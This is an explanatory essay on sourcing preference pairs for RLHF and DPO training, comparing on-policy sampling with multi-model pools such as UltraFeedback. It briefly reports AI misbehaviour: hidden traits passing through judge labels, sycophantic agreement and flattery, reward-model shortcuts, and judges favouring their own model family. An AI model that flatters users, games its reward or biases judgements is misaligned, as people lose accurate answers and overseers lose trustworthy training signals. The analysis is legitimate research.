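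A judge can introduce the same lean even if the generator has no hidden preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write five number lists per prompt. A second copy, told to love a certain animal, acted as judge. The chosen list was the one that became most probable under that instruction, and the rejected list the one that became least probable. The researchers then compared a student trained on these pairs with DPO to one trained on the reversed labels. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability on 82% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance. When the judge instead picked between two lists by answering in words, as judges normally do, the same comparison gave 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preference did not pass in the intended direction.

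These results are consistent with the arithmetic of shared traits. Neither list mentions an animal, but the lists differ in other ways, and some of those differences correlate with the judge's preference. One is the size of the numbers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that telling a judge to love a particular animal shifted how much it favoured larger numbers. They trained students by reinforcement learning on the students' own outputs, with the judge's log-probability for each output as the reward. The students picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 experimental settings. The effects were small, typically a change of several percent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

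Inspecting the pairs is therefore a weak test of whether they differ in a hidden trait. Feng and colleagues rechecked a published dataset of everyday answers by a model told to love Catholicism. An earlier filter had removed anything that seemed to reveal the preference, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer model given the same filtering instructions rejected about half of the answers it checked that contained such words, and 2% of the others. When a student was trained on data that the newer model had filtered, it named Catholicism about half as often, though this was a single run with the smallest LoRA add-on.

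## The case for drawing both responses from the model being trained

If a preference pair can pass on a trait that readers don't notice, developers have to consider where the responses come from as well as inspect the data. One option is to sample both responses from the model being trained, and to sample again as training changes it. With this on-policy approach, the two responses don't differ in traits that the model always shows. The argument for it is that leaving those traits alone is safer than teaching the model the wrong thing about them.

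When different models write the chosen and rejected responses, a reward model can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without making a response better. Suppose a strong model writes every chosen response, a weak model writes every rejected one, and only the strong model opens with "Certainly". The reward model can then get every training pair right by checking the first word. If the model being trained writes both responses and always opens with "Certainly", the word can't predict the label. The same holds for how the model describes itself. If its developer has already trained it to name its maker correctly, it gains little from thousands of comparisons with a rival's chatbot that names a different company.

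On-policy pairs also focus the judge on mistakes the policy actually makes. If a policy makes a particular algebra slip in 30% of its answers to a problem, 42% of pairs of its answers will have the slip in only one answer, which gives the judge a chance to reject it. This can't happen when the pairs come from two other models that never make the slip.

The policy also changes during training, while the preference data stay the same. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on the initial model's outputs, which tend to earn low rewards, can stop matching human preferences once the policy earns higher rewards. The usual solution is to repeat the whole process with new comparisons from the updated policy, which works but is slow and expensive.

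The protection against shortcuts covers only shared traits, so a trait that varies among the policy's own responses can still mislead. When Anthropic collected comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. They rarely checked facts, so a made-up link could look like evidence. Length is another example. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes policies that gave much longer answers after training, and repeated rounds of on-policy training made this worse.

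### How developers have collected on-policy pairs

Anthropic's workers chatted with a model and saw two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful one and continued the conversation from there. In separate conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The data came in three batches:

- The first had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. All the responses came from one model with 52 billion parameters, which behaved much like an ordinary language model that had been shown examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue.
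- For the second, Anthropic trained a reward model on the first batch and used it to select the best of several samples, usually 16, from the same language model. This gave 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons.
- The third had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Anthropic collected it over about five weeks from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which it updated roughly once a week.

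In the first batch, the responses could differ only through random sampling. In the second, the reward model had already filtered them, so they probably differed less in the qualities it measured. In the third, Anthropic often ran several policies at once, and a pair could contain responses from two of them. Anthropic had trained these policies on different amounts of data or different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, so their responses could differ in more ways. It ran them together mainly to compare them, and thought this might also make the data more diverse. Still, nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters and came from the same developer, and any habit they shared would appear in both responses.

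For *Llama 2* (2023), workers wrote prompts and chose between two responses to each. To increase the contrast between the responses, Meta sampled them from two variants of the model at varying temperatures. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it gathered pairs from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of responses it hasn't seen. These aren't strictly same-model pairs, but the variants were closely related, and changing the temperature leaves much of a model's style in place.

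Meta's safety data show that two such responses often match even in whether they are safe. In 18% of the pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was unsafe. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so 44% of all responses were unsafe. If the two responses to each prompt had been independent draws with that overall rate, at least 49% of pairs would have differed. Only 18% did, most likely because the two variants tended to give unsafe answers to the same prompts. Meta had also discarded pairs in which a worker preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the 18% understates the difference rate by an unknown amount.

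For image-related tasks, Meta later moved further from same-model pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human comparisons between responses from a pool of the best recent models, which Meta updated weekly. Meta also added rejected responses that were closer to on-policy, using samples left over after it chose the best ones for another stage of training.

Collecting human labels takes days or weeks, and the policy can change a great deal in that time. Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the delay by using a language model as the judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the procedure. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses, the judge picks one, and a loss such as DPO's updates the policy, which then writes the next pair. This is the purest form of the on-policy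 approach, but it also gives the least contrast, because both responses come from one model at one moment. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) objects that asking the judge only to choose between two responses limits what it can contribute, and that losses like DPO's, which were designed for fixed datasets, are poorly suited to continuous updating.

Regenerating the responses only once, before training, takes less compute. *SimPO* (2024) did this with existing chat models and ranked their responses with a reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe that became popular. It takes the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose original answers came from many models, and samples about five answers to each prompt from the policy. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

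Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses gives more contrast than pairing two at random, but only in traits that affect the reward model's scores. Suppose a trait appears in 98% of the policy's responses. Two random responses differ in it 3.9% of the time, while a set of five includes at least one response without it 9.6% of the time. If the reward model strongly penalizes the trait, a response without it will be chosen whenever there is one, so 9.6% of pairs will differ in the trait. If the trait doesn't affect the score, the figure stays at 3.9%.

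This recipe also depends on a reward model that was trained earlier on other pairs, often written by other models. Any shortcut it learned from those pairs affects which of the policy's responses is chosen. On-policy sampling keeps authorship from predicting the label within the new pairs, but it can't correct the reward model's mistakes. *SimPO* found that a stronger reward model improved the results significantly.

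### Testing on-policy against off-policy responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early systematic comparison of training on fixed preference data and on fresh samples from the model being trained. The researchers began with toy problems in which the correct reward was known. In one, a model had to learn to write the shortest possible completions, and the researchers skewed the lengths in the preference data to make it unlike the model's own writing. DPO on the fixed data reached an average length of 11.8, although results varied widely, while DPO on fresh samples reached 0, the best possible. When the fixed data resembled the model's writing, both versions reached a length of 1, but the on-policy version took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3.

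On-policy sampling helped most when the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. Fresh samples made little difference when the target was the average length in the dataset, which the model already produced often. Fresher samples also led to higher rewards when a 1.4-billion-parameter language model was trained on more realistic prompts.

A reward model trained on the original fixed pairs labelled the policy's fresh responses, so the gains didn't depend on new human judgements. But the reward model had to score responses unlike those it had learned from. Tajwar and colleagues therefore conclude that on-policy training requires preference data with broader coverage than the starting model's own responses. A developer who follows this advice can't draw all the reward model's training pairs from the initial policy, which is a significant concession.

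Their experiments do not settle whether a policy should learn from other models' responses. They mainly compared fresh samples with stale ones, and in the realistic test both came from the same line of models. Two later studies compared a policy's own responses with those of other models.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) changed only the source of the responses, keeping the training method and the reward model that labelled them the same. They started from two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 Instruct and a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, and for the on-policy pairs each model answered the same 60,000 prompts. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and the score is the share of wins, adjusted for length.

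With Llama, on-policy training beat off-policy training by 5.7 percentage points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. A plausible explanation is that a policy's own attempts at a mathematics problem often include both right and wrong answers, which provide the contrast that training needs. Its attempts at a story may all resemble each other, as the "time is a river" metaphors did, and other models can supply ideas it wouldn't have produced.

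Over all prompts, the two sources were nearly equal, and a half-and-half mixture beat both.

| Training data | Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| UltraFeedback's responses | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The policy's own responses | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

A second dataset showed the same pattern. To test whether the mixture did better because it was more diverse, Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own responses more varied. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the score slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%. Asking the model for a response different from its earlier ones gave 21.4%, which is worse than no preference training. The reward model rated these varied responses lower, and they concluded that diversity doesn't help if it comes from bad answers.

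The reward model also gave the responses in the mixture a much higher average score (−3.4) than the policy's own responses at a temperature of 1 (−9.4), so some of the mixture's advantage may come from better answers by stronger models. When the researchers trained on selected parts of UltraFeedback, choosing pairs with high-quality responses usually worked better than choosing pairs that the policy was likely to have written itself.

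Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the better source of responses depends on the model being trained and can change during training. They trained three models for two rounds with DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own in each round. The same judge labelled both sets of responses. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval score, in percentage points, after one round of training from each starting point.

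| Starting point | UltraFeedback's responses | The policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (24.6%) | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3 after a round on UltraFeedback's | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama 3 after a round on its own | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr (8.1%) | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr after a round on UltraFeedback's | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr after a round on its own | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (5.8%) | +0.2 | −1.6 |
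| Phi-2 after a round on UltraFeedback's | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 after a round on its own | +1.5 | +1.3 |

Llama 3, which had already been through extensive training as a chat model, always gained more from its own responses. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, always did better with UltraFeedback's responses. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses at first, but after one round of training on those, it gained four times as much from its own.

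The researchers explain this by distinguishing two stages. At first, a weak policy rarely writes a response the judge would rate highly, so comparing its own attempts teaches it little about good responses, and it needs diverse responses from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, it gains more from high-quality data, and its own samples become useful.

To separate diversity from authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs added only 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses. After a round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, while more training on UltraFeedback added 3.0. Both results fit the two-stage account. But the datasets also differed in other ways, so diversity may not be the whole reason for UltraFeedback's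 early success.

Sun, Li and colleagues offer a practical test for which stage a policy is in. The judge compares the policy's responses with those in the off-policy dataset, and if the policy's responses win more than half the time, it should train on them. Llama 3's responses won 62% of the time and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback. The test correctly predicted the better source in all these cases. It was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses then won 58% of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback's still helped more.

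The pattern was less reliable with a different loss, SLiC-HF. Llama 3 scored 28.9% after a round of training on UltraFeedback's responses. According to the test, the next round should have used Llama 3's own responses, but switching to them cut the score to 12.7%.

The two studies also got different results for similar models. In one, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while in the other, Llama 3.1 gained slightly less from its own. The studies used different judges and sampling procedures, and either difference could explain this. Both measured overall answer quality, mostly with language models as judges. Neither tested whether other models' responses changed how the policy described itself or gave it new habits, which is the main risk that on-policy pairs are supposed to avoid. A comparison of self-generated and multi-model data for safety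 training is more relevant to that risk.

### What repeated rounds can change

On-policy pairs contain little evidence about a trait that the policy nearly always shows, but repeated rounds of training can increase that evidence. Suppose the judge dislikes a trait that appears in 90% of the policy's responses, and each round divides the odds of the trait by three. With $\beta = 0.1$, this corresponds to a score of about −0.11 for the trait. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, then 1 to 1, then 1 to 3, so the trait's share falls from 90% to 75%, 50% and 25%. The difference rate, $2p(1-p)$, goes from 18% to 37.5%, 50% and 37.5%. Because the first round makes the trait less common, the second round has about twice as many informative pairs.

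The same process is much slower to start if the trait appears in 99.9% of responses.

| Round | Trait's share, starting at 90% | Differing pairs in 10,000 | Trait's share, starting at 99.9% | Differing pairs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,800 | 99.9% | 20 |
| 2 | 75% | 3,750 | 99.7% | 60 |
| 3 | 50% | 5,000 | 99.1% | 177 |
| 4 | 25% | 3,750 | 97.4% | 512 |
| 5 | 10% | 1,800 | 92.5% | 1,388 |

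If the trait starts in 99.9% of responses, it takes seven rounds to bring it below half. Seven rounds would be a lot, since Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2's chat model with human feedback and Anthropic's weekly updates lasted about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the judge's preference correctly from the pairs that differ, which is a strong assumption when there are only 20. If the judge dislikes the trait only mildly and chooses the response without it 55% of the time, there is about a one-in-four chance that the response with the trait wins most of the 20 comparisons. The reward model may then reward the trait. If training then triples the odds of the trait instead of dividing them by three, the next 10,000 pairs will contain only about seven that differ, which makes the mistake harder to correct. The few responses without the trait may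 also be unusual in other ways.

The same process can make a trait that judges like at first hard to remove later. Suppose half of a policy's responses praise the user's question, judges prefer those responses, and each round of training triples the odds of praise. After four rounds, about 99% of responses contain praise. If the developer then decides the praise is excessive and tells judges to mark it down, fewer than 3% of new pairs will contain one response with praise and one without.

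At $p=1$, running more rounds never helps, because the first round has no differing pairs for later rounds to build on. The same is true of a trait that depends entirely on the prompt.

### When the two responses grow alike

Successful training can also reduce the difference in general quality between the two responses, because a policy's worst responses improve along with its best. Anthropic found that its reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly, though this may be partly because they had seen few such pairs in training. In *Llama 2*, the reward model for helpfulness matched workers' preferences on 81% of helpfulness pairs where workers found one response significantly better. On pairs where workers saw almost no difference or were unsure, it matched only 55% of the time, close to chance.

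*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this narrowing in self-rewarding training, where the policy also acts as the judge. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, according to a separate judge. The model's internal representations of these responses also became more similar.

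Under certain assumptions, DPO's training signal provably weakens when the model represents the two responses similarly. DPO's update depends on the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Under those assumptions, the size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the update approaches zero as that distance does. This extends the argument about shared traits from a single feature to the whole response.

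The result describes what happens in the limit, and in the experiment training slowed but did not stop. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval still rose in every round, from 11.0% after the first to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, it peaked in the third round. Successful training also narrows the gap between the policy's best and worst answers to some extent, which leaves it less to learn from that judge.

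One remedy is to choose pairs with a larger gap in score. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and tried pairs from different points in the score range. When the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the average and the rejected one scored one above, a Llama 3 policy reached 34.6% on AlpacaEval. When the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the average, the policy reached 48.2%. Widening the gap further didn't help, and pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 200 responses gave a result about three points lower.

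*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found that below a certain sampling temperature, which varies by model, repeated samples are nearly identical and can't form useful pairs. Above that threshold, somewhat lower temperatures worked better in a test with a small Gemma model because they produced rejected responses that were harder to tell from the chosen ones.

Wang and colleagues instead use responses from other versions of the policy as well. In each round, the current policy and the initial one both write seven responses. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected response, and the current policy's best becomes the provisional chosen response. Training on these pairs with DPO produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of these scores higher than the provisional chosen response, it replaces it. The current policy then trains on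 the updated pairs.

With about the same computing budget, two rounds of this method gave a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training. Most of the gain came from using the initial model's responses. Without the future model, the method still reached 29.1%, but it needed four rounds. The benefit was 18 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but less than one point for a Llama model with 70 billion.

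Drawing one response from an older version of the model can also restore contrast in particular traits. For the trait that fell from 90% to 25% over three rounds, two responses from the current policy differ 37.5% of the time, but a response from the initial policy and one from the current policy differ 70% of the time.

This reintroduces the risk that on-policy sampling is meant to remove. If the initial policy always wrote the rejected response and the current policy always wrote the chosen one, the trait would be on the rejected side in 96% of the differing pairs, whether or not it affected the judge's scores. Any habit the policy had picked up by accident since the start would appear more often on the chosen side, and training would reinforce it. Wang and colleagues' method is less extreme, because the current policy sometimes writes the rejected response too. Length may be one such habit,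 since the average answer grew by 56% with their method and by 42% with ordinary self-rewarding training. Longer answers don't explain the whole improvement, though, because the length-adjusted win rate was also higher with their method, at 27.9% compared with 19.9%.

Meta ran into a related problem when it fine-tuned Llama 2 on the policy's highest-scoring responses. The third version was trained only on samples from the second and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all previous rounds, and it reports considerable improvement but no figures. Samples from earlier versions can restore an ability that training has eroded, or variation in a trait that has become uniform. They can't supply contrast in a trait that every version, including the initial policy, has shown in every response.

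## The case for drawing responses from many models

If every version of a policy has always shown a trait, the contrast has to come from another source, such as a multi-model pool, in which several different models respond to each prompt. People who favour pools argue that one model's good answers tend to have similar strengths and its bad answers similar flaws, so a reward model trained only on these answers learns to rank a narrow range of writing. A pool adds mistakes, styles and kinds of good answer that no single model produces.

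*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) describes the dataset that made this approach popular. The dataset uses a pool of models partly to vary the responses and partly to keep style from predicting quality. If a pool contains both strong and weak models from one family, that family's style appears in both good and bad responses, so a reward model gains less by rewarding the style itself.

### UltraFeedback, step by step

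Cui and colleagues began with 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They took every prompt from TruthfulQA and from FalseQA's training set, both of which test truthfulness. They added 10,000 prompts each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, 20,000 from ShareGPT, and a varied sample of language tasks from FLAN.

The pool had 17 models, all now several generations old. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard). Ten were descended from Meta's LLaMA models, including three sizes of Llama 2 Chat and three of WizardLM. The other four were MPT, Falcon, StarChat and Pythia. For each prompt, the researchers picked four different models at random and collected one response from each, for a total of about 256,000 responses.

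They also put a short principle in each model's system prompt. They wrote one principle for each quality they wanted to encourage, and GPT-4 wrote ten more. One principle was to use words such as "perhaps" when unsure, and another was to end with a confidence level, such as 80%. They chose a principle at random for each response, so two responses could differ in how much they hedged just because their principles differed.

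GPT-4 then read the prompt with all four responses and scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used a written guide for each aspect and gave a short reason for each score. To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged each response's four scores and used the averages to form 340,025 preference pairs.

A reward model trained only on these pairs agreed with human choices 65.1% of the time on WebGPT, a dataset it had not trained on. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison reached 62.6%. Cui and colleagues did not also have a single model answer the same prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the pool of models contributed.

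### What open recipes do now

The Allen Institute for AI kept the basic design for its open models. For *Tulu 3* (2024), it updated and enlarged the pool of models, drew four per prompt, and had GPT-4o score the responses on the same four aspects. It used the response with the highest average score as the chosen one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one. For some prompts, one response came from the policy and the other from an outside model. Including these pairs gave better average results than using outside models alone.

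*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar recipe, with responses from 20 permissively licensed models and from development versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o again judged the responses. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model covered about 367,000 prompts.

The institute's next recipe was a hybrid. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), too few open models could write out long chains of reasoning to fill a good pool, so the institute trained its reasoning model on pairs in which a large Qwen model always wrote the chosen response and a small one the rejected response. For the ordinary chat model, it combined this kind of data with pairs from a pool and found that the two complemented each other. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter chat model used 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models and 125,000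 from a pool of 23 open models whose responses GPT-4.1 judged. A model trained only on the pool half agreed sycophantically with users less often than one trained only on the Qwen half. The halves also differ in how the responses were judged, so the variety of models in the pool may not be the reason.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent recipe that uses 30 open models from 12 families. All 30 answer each prompt, and a small network predicts each response's score and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks two responses for the judge. The researchers designed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, to find pairs with a large gap in quality. To compare these with simpler ways of choosing pairs, they trained a reward model and a policy on each resulting dataset.

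| Pairs | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 (from 29.0%) | Policy's average gain after DPO (from 50.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two random responses from the pool | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| The best and worst of the 30 | +31.8 | +11.1 |
| DRTS | +31.2 | +12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | +33.9 | +12.0 |
| Fixed pair: large Qwen model over small one | +10.0 | +13.7 |

The fixed pair gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, since its training responses came from only two closely related models. Pairing two random responses from the pool gave a much better reward model, even though these pairs had no planned gap in quality. The fixed pair's lead with DPO also came mostly from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, and the pair's results fell sharply with two alternatives to DPO.

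This is the most direct evidence that a reward model benefits from a pool, but the comparison changes both where the responses come from and how the better one is chosen. In the fixed pair, the larger model's response is assumed to be better, whereas a judge scored the pool's responses. Curci and colleagues compared fixed pairs with a pool without using a judge for either. They ranked nine models by benchmark results, sorted them into three tiers, and always treated the response from the higher tier as the chosen one. Compared with the average fixed pair, this raised the gain from DPO for three of the four policies they trained, such as from 0.8 to 2.0 points for a small Gemma model. The fourth policy gained almost nothing either way. All four improved more on pairs from a pool with a judge, so variety among the generators accounts for only part of the advantage.

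### What a pool adds to the difference rate

Suppose a pool has $M$ models, and model $i$ shows a trait in a share $p_i$ of its responses. Pick a model at random for each of two responses, independently, so that the same model may come up twice. Each response then shows the trait with probability $\bar p$, the average of the $p_i$, and the difference rate is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The variance of the $p_i$ is the average of their squares minus $\bar p^2$. Substituting this splits the difference rate into two parts:

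$$2\bar p(1-\bar p)\;=\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}2p_i(1-p_i)\;+\;2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The sum is the average difference rate of same-model pairs. The pool adds the variance term, which depends only on how much the models differ on the trait. UltraFeedback never uses the same model twice for one prompt, which multiplies the variance term by $M/(M-1)$, or 17/16.

| How often the 17 models show the trait | Difference within models | Added by the pool | Difference rate |
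|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, half the time | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All of them, 98% of the time | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Sixteen 98% of the time, one 2% | 4% | 11% | 15% |
| One always, sixteen never | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Eight always, nine never | 0% | 53% | 53% |
| All of them, always | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If one of UltraFeedback's 17 models always shows a trait and the others never do, 2/17 of pairs drawn from two different models will differ in that trait. With one pair per prompt, that is about 7,500 pairs. Two responses from the same model would never differ in it. A larger pool includes more such traits, but fewer pairs differ in each one. With 30 models, the share falls to 2/30, or about 7%.

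Pools also help with traits that depend on the prompt, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If one model in the pool adds a disclaimer to every medical answer and another never does, medical prompts will produce pairs in which only one response has a disclaimer.

A large pool of models does not guarantee variety. Ten of UltraFeedback's 17 models came from one extended family, and even unrelated models often converge on the same ideas, as Jiang and colleagues found with metaphors about time. The difference rate for a trait is zero if all the models show it every time or if none ever does. The second case matters when the policy has a habit that no model in the pool shares, because the pairs then can't show whether judges like it.

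Adding the policy's responses to the pool, as the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 recipes do, lets the judge compare the policy's own habits with those of other models. If every pair matches the policy against another model, a trait that only the policy shows will differ in every pair. But the policy may also be weaker than the other models. Phi-2's responses, for example, won only 23% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's, so any habit unique to Phi-2 would be on the losing side 77% of the time, even if the judge had no objection to it.

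The same difficulty affects every trait a model always shows. Suppose only Bard names Google as its maker, only Bard opens with a certain greeting, and it does both in every response. Whenever a pair differs in one of these traits, it differs in the other in the same direction. The pairs can determine the sum of the two weights, but not how much of it belongs to the greeting. If Bard usually wins because it is more accurate, the greeting may also get some of the credit.

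A pool of models can separate only a limited number of such traits. If each model either always or never shows each trait, a list of 0s and 1s describes the model completely, and each preference pair gives the difference between two of these lists. Differences among $M$ lists span at most $M-1$ independent directions, however many prompts there are, so 17 models can separate the effects of at most 16 traits. A fixed pair of models gives only one direction, which combines all the constant differences between them. This limit does not apply to traits that vary between responses or prompts.

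Including several sizes of the same model helps separate accuracy from style. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat presumably have similar styles but differ in accuracy, so comparing their responses gives evidence about accuracy with style held roughly constant. Experiments on shortcuts are needed to test whether this is enough to stop a reward model from scoring responses by which model wrote them.

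### Which differences the judge responds to

When responses vary in a trait, the judge can express a preference about it, but may not have one. If half of a pool's responses mention the model's maker, these mentions are uncorrelated with the responses' other traits, and the judge ignores them, the data will push the weight on such mentions towards zero. Training on a pool can therefore replace the score inherited from the base model with indifference, which the developer may or may not want.

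*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) split UltraFeedback into responses from its highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring models and trained on each part separately. It concluded that GPT-4's choices as judge mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses.

UltraFeedback's four aspects barely measure persona. Instruction-following covers whether a response meets the task's goal and any restrictions, such as a required format, so a persona affects this score only if the user asks for one, as in role play. Helpfulness covers whether the answer is useful and correct, though a warm tone might raise the score somewhat.

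The truthfulness rating should in principle lower the score for a false self-description. But as Cui and colleagues describe the procedure, GPT-4 rated the four responses to a prompt from their text alone. "I was made by OpenAI" is true if GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote it and false if Falcon did, and GPT-4 had no evident way to tell which model had. Cui and colleagues define honesty as a model knowing the limits of its knowledge and expressing uncertainty. "As an AI language model, I can't be sure" could score well by that definition, so the honesty rating may reward a cautious persona. The Llama 2 Chat models did score higher on honesty, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier training on human feedback.

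None of the aspects covers whether a model should describe itself or what character it should have. Most of the prompts don't mention the subject either.

An example printed by Cui and colleagues shows how a persona can gain credit anyway. A user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. Llama 2 Chat opens with "Hello! I'm happy to help you with your question", while the other three models go straight to the answer. On instruction-following, GPT-4 scores the Falcon response 3, the GPT-4 response 4, and the Llama 2 Chat and UltraLM responses 5 each. Its reasons concern how fully each response covers the question, and none mentions the greeting. Yet the response with the greeting wins two of its three pairings and ties the third, and a reward model receives only these results, not GPT-4's reasons.

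All four responses in the same example advise the user to consult a health professional, so the pool did not vary this trait. GPT-4 praised the advice in its reasons for the two responses that scored 5, but no pair of these responses could train a reward model to favor it.

### Wrong names and how developers remove them

When a pool contains models from many companies, its responses may name different companies as the model's maker, and a policy trained on them could learn to name the wrong one. Few published figures show how often such responses appear in preference data, but the data for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning give a rough idea of the scale.

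Before training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Allen Institute removed responses in which a model claimed an identity other than Olmo, along with irrelevant prompts such as requests for photos. *Olmo 3* gives the dataset's size as 2,268,468 examples before these removals and 2,253,916 after, a drop of 0.6%. The part with prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, shrank by 8.2%. These figures combine both kinds of removal and cover single responses, so they don't measure how common wrong identities are in preference pairs. An earlier filter had also removed mentions of other developers.

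The institute filters mainly the chosen responses in its preference data. When it built later versions of OLMo 2, it noticed a problem with examples that mentioned a "date cutoff", the point at which a model's knowledge ends. Models trained on them made up cutoff dates and began responses with "As an AI language model". The institute removed such examples from the fine-tuning data and, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the same filter to the chosen responses in the 32-billion-parameter model's preference data.

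For Olmo 3's reasoning model, it again checked the chosen responses for other developers' names and cutoff dates, but deliberately left the rejected ones alone, reasoning that a faulty rejected response might provide a useful contrast.

Filtering only one side of the preference pairs creates a preference that no judge expressed. If a statement such as "I was developed by Alibaba" remains only in rejected responses, every pair in which only one response contains it counts against it. The best-fitting score for the statement then has no lower limit, and training will keep pushing it down. This is useful for a policy that Alibaba didn't develop, but it could also penalize correct statements with similar wording, such as "I was developed by the Allen Institute for AI". The institute teaches the correct identity separately, with 290 examples in the fine-tuning data.

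Such filters catch names, dates and stock phrases, but they can't remove a model's tone or its choice of what to discuss. Sun, Yin and colleagues could usually identify which model wrote a response even after shuffling its words.

### Judges that prefer their own family

A pool also lets in a bias that same-model pairs keep out. Suppose a judge's choice depends on the gap in quality between two responses, plus a bonus $b$ for text from the judge's own family:

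$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(q_1-q_2+b\,(F_1-F_2)\big),$$

where $q$ is quality and $F$ is 1 if a response comes from the judge's family and 0 if not. In a same-model pair, $F_1=F_2$ and the bonus cancels. In a pool, it affects every pair in which exactly one response comes from the family.

GPT-4 was the judge for UltraFeedback, and the pool of 17 models that wrote the responses included two from OpenAI, GPT-4 itself and GPT-3.5 Turbo. As a result, 22% of random pairs have exactly one OpenAI response. The GPT models scored highest on all four aspects. They were probably the best models in the pool, so the scores alone can't show whether GPT-4 also favoured responses from OpenAI models.

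Even a slight bias could matter after training. Suppose the judge picks its own family's response 55% of the time when quality is equal, which corresponds to $b=0.2$. If a reward model learns this as a bonus for the family's style, and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of that style by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A policy that wrote in that style 10% of the time before training would do so 45% of the time afterward.

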